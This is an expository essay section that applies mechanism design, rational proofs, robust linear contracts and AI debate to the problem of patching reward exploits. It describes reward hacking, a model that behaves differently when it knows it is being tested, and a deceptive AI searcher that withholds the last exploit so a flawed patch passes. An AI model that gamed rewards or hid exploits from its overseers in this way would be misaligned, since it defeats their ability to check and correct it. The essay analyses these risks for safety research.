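Sometimes a designer can choose rules that work whatever the agent knows or wants, without having to predict its response. The standard example is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, describe three bidders who value an item at $2 million (Alice), $1.7 million (Bob) and $1 million (Carol). If they all bid honestly, Alice wins and pays $1.7million. Bidding higher wouldn't change her price, and bidding lower would make no difference unless she bid less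 than Bob and lost the item, along with her $300,000 profit. The seller only has to observe the bids and collect the payment.

Economists call such rules *incentive compatible*. The auction is one case of a general method known as VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The designer asks each participant how much every possible outcome is worth to them and chooses the outcome with the highest total. She then pays each participant the total value the others declared for that outcome, adjusted by an amount the participant can't influence. Each participant's gain therefore rises and falls with the total, so nobody benefits from making her choose a worse outcome.

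This works only if the seller finds the best outcome exactly, which can be NP-hard when she is selling many items in combination. Nisan and Ronen prove that nearly every reasonable shortcut gives participants a reason to lie. Suppose a faulty auction program picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice, the highest bidder, would do better to bid just below Bob, and Bob might then want to bid below her. The seller no longer has to search through the bidders' strategies, but she still has a hard problem to solve in choosing the outcome.

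Nisan and Ronen's solution is to let the participants help. Along with an honest declaration, each participant can submit an *appeal*, which suggests different inputs for the program. The program tries these inputs too and keeps whichever outcome has the highest declared total. A participant who finds a profitable lie can submit it as an appeal instead, so the participants' search for loopholes improves the result.

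The main limitation of VCG for patching is that it is designed to satisfy the participants. A developer dividing computing time among several AI systems might want that, but a developer whose chatbot earns reward through flattery doesn't want to count that reward as a benefit.

### Paying for answers without checking them

A designer might be able to get a more powerful agent to solve the Σ₂ᵖ problem for her. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) show how someone limited to polynomial-time computation can get correct answers from an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent may lie, but only to increase its payment.

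Suppose the designer wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false to n variables satisfy a logical formula. Counting them could take exponential time. She asks the agent for the number and converts it into a fraction q of all assignments. She then tries one assignment at random. Let b be 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. After some rearrangement, the payment that Azar and Micali use is

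$$2 - 2(b-q)^2$$

If a fraction p of the assignments satisfy the formula, reporting q instead lowers the agent's average payment by 2(q − p)², so the agent earns most by telling the truth. For example, three variables have eight possible assignments. If six satisfy the formula, an agent that reports six earns 1.625 on average, while reporting seven earns about 1.594 and reporting eight earns 1.5. The designer never checks the count, and testing one random assignment gives far too little evidence to confirm it.

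Toda's theorem implies that a single count of this kind is enough to answer any question in Σ₂ᵖ. The designer could therefore ask whether there is a patch that no strategy exploits and, in theory, pay the agent so that the correct answer is its best choice. She could find the patch with 20 questions, the first being whether some working patch starts with the bit 0. However, the agent might lie early on to get later questions that pay more. Azar and Micali solve a similar problem by making each payment so much smaller than the one before that the agent can't gain by lying early.

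The designer has to state her question as an exact formula and be able to test a random case. This requires a formal definition of an exploit, which the programmers in the heroin story lacked.

The agent also has to respond to minute differences in payment. With 100 variables, miscounting by one lowers its payment by about 10⁻⁶⁰ on average. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) considers a lazy agent that gives the right answer only if doing so raises its payment by some minimum amount. Larger payments can solve that problem, but they don't help an agent that learns by trial and error, because the random variation in its payments grows by the same factor. And if the agent cares even slightly about which patch the designer chooses, that preference could easily outweigh a difference of 10⁻⁶⁰.

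### Giving the agent a share of the output

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a contract problem in which the designer knows some of the agent's available actions, but there may be others she has never thought of. She can observe the output but not the action, and she can't pay the agent less than zero. She judges each contract by how well it works in the worst case.

Suppose she knows of one action, which produces an output of 900 and costs the agent 100. She offers the agent a third of the output. The agent can then earn 300 − 100 = 200 from the known action, so it will choose an unknown action only if it earns at least 200 from that. Since she keeps two units for every unit she pays, she is sure to get at least 400 on average. If the agent's share is α, the general guarantee is

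$$\text{designer's payoff} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \times \text{agent's best payoff from the known actions}$$

In this example, a share of one quarter guarantees her 375 and a share of one half guarantees her 350. A share of one third is the best choice.

Now suppose she pays a flat 300 whenever the output is at least 450. If the agent takes the known action, it gets 300 and she keeps 600, as before. But if the agent also has an action, unknown to her, that produces exactly 450 at no cost, the agent prefers that action under the flat payment, and she keeps only 150. Under the linear contract, the same action would earn the agent only 150, so it would stay with the known one.

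Carroll proves that no contract has a better worst-case guarantee than the best linear one. The designer can predict only that the agent will do at least as well for itself as it could with the known actions. She can turn this into a guarantee for herself only if her payoff rises with the agent's. For any contract with such a guarantee, Carroll constructs a linear contract whose guarantee is at least as good.

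Linear contracts are robust, but a designer who knew all the agent's actions could do much better with a contract tailored to them. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the shortfall of linear contracts grows in proportion to the number of actions. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) add a supervisor who signs the designer's contract and then hires the agent. Linear contracts are still best if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, but not always if the supervisor knows only as much as the designer and, like the designer, prepares for the worst case.

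The guarantee requires the measured output to be what the designer values. If the agent can fake that output, it still earns its share, and the designer gets nothing of value. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with interpreting the reward model as a contract and reward hacking as the result of an incomplete contract. A designer who could measure everything she cares about could use that measurement as the agent's objective and would have little need for patches. A linear contract would still be useful if the agent had costs or goals of its own.

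### Hardness also limits the agent

Computational hardness can also help the designer. If exploits are too hard for the agent to find, it may never use them. A patch then only has to withstand the strategies this agent can discover.

Researchers have tried to design auctions and similar rules that are computationally hard to manipulate. Nisan and Ronen note that, as far as they know, such manipulations are hard to find only in the worst case and may be easy to find in typical cases. The argument against patching has the same weakness. Anyone who thinks worst-case theorems are weak evidence about a designer's chances of finding a good patch should also hesitate to rely on worst-case hardness to stop an agent.

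Hardness gives no such protection in the four theorems on reward and penalty design, because only the designer's problem is hard and the agent can find its best response quickly.

Even when the agent's search is hard, its task is easier than the designer's, because the agent needs only one exploit while the designer must find them all. If 1,000 of a billion strategies are exploits, an agent that tries strategies at random will find one after about a million attempts, on average. The designer can run the same search before release, with the same chance of success per attempt. But finding one exploit doesn't reveal the other 999, and a deployed system may make far more attempts than the designer could. The protection that a hard search provides also weakens as agents become more capable.

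An agent that searches badly is also harder to steer. Carroll's guarantee fails if the agent overlooks the known action, and a rational proof fails if the agent can't work out the answer. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. It proposes measuring how strongly the agent responds instead of assuming it finds its best response.

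### What more computing power can't supply

Even with Christiano's box, the designer has to write the program that recognises an exploit. Christiano argued that if we can test whether a model behaves badly on a given input, the box can search for any input on which it does. A commenter called Ofer replied that a deceptive model's behaviour may depend on whether we are able to test it, and doubted that anyone could write a program that identifies bad behaviour on every input. Christiano hoped to get most of such a program from the box. He added that a designer who can't recognise bad behaviour on a particular input would also have trouble specifying a good objective.

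The designer also needs to know what the agent can do and what it believes. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the designer knows how the environment works, but the agent acts on a different and possibly mistaken model of it. She has to estimate the agent's model by offering contracts and observing how the agent responds. She can then calculate the cheapest contract with standard methods.

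The designer may also be unable to trust the search for exploits. The box always returns the true maximum, but in practice she might ask another AI system to do the search. She can test any exploit it reports, but a report that there are none gives her nothing to check. A deceptive system could search honestly in every round until the last, then withhold the remaining exploit so that a flawed patch passes.

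One possible remedy is to give a second system a reason to expose the first. In a debate, one AI could propose a patch and a rival could try to exploit it, so the designer only has to judge one patch against one exploit. Even if the debate is longer, she may not need to read much of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer to a question, there is a debate that a judge can decide by inspecting at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits.

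These results assume that both sides argue as well as possible. Outside mathematics, debate also depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and regard it as an empirical question for each setting. If the two systems tend to miss the same things, or both benefit from hiding the exploit, the rival may not report it.
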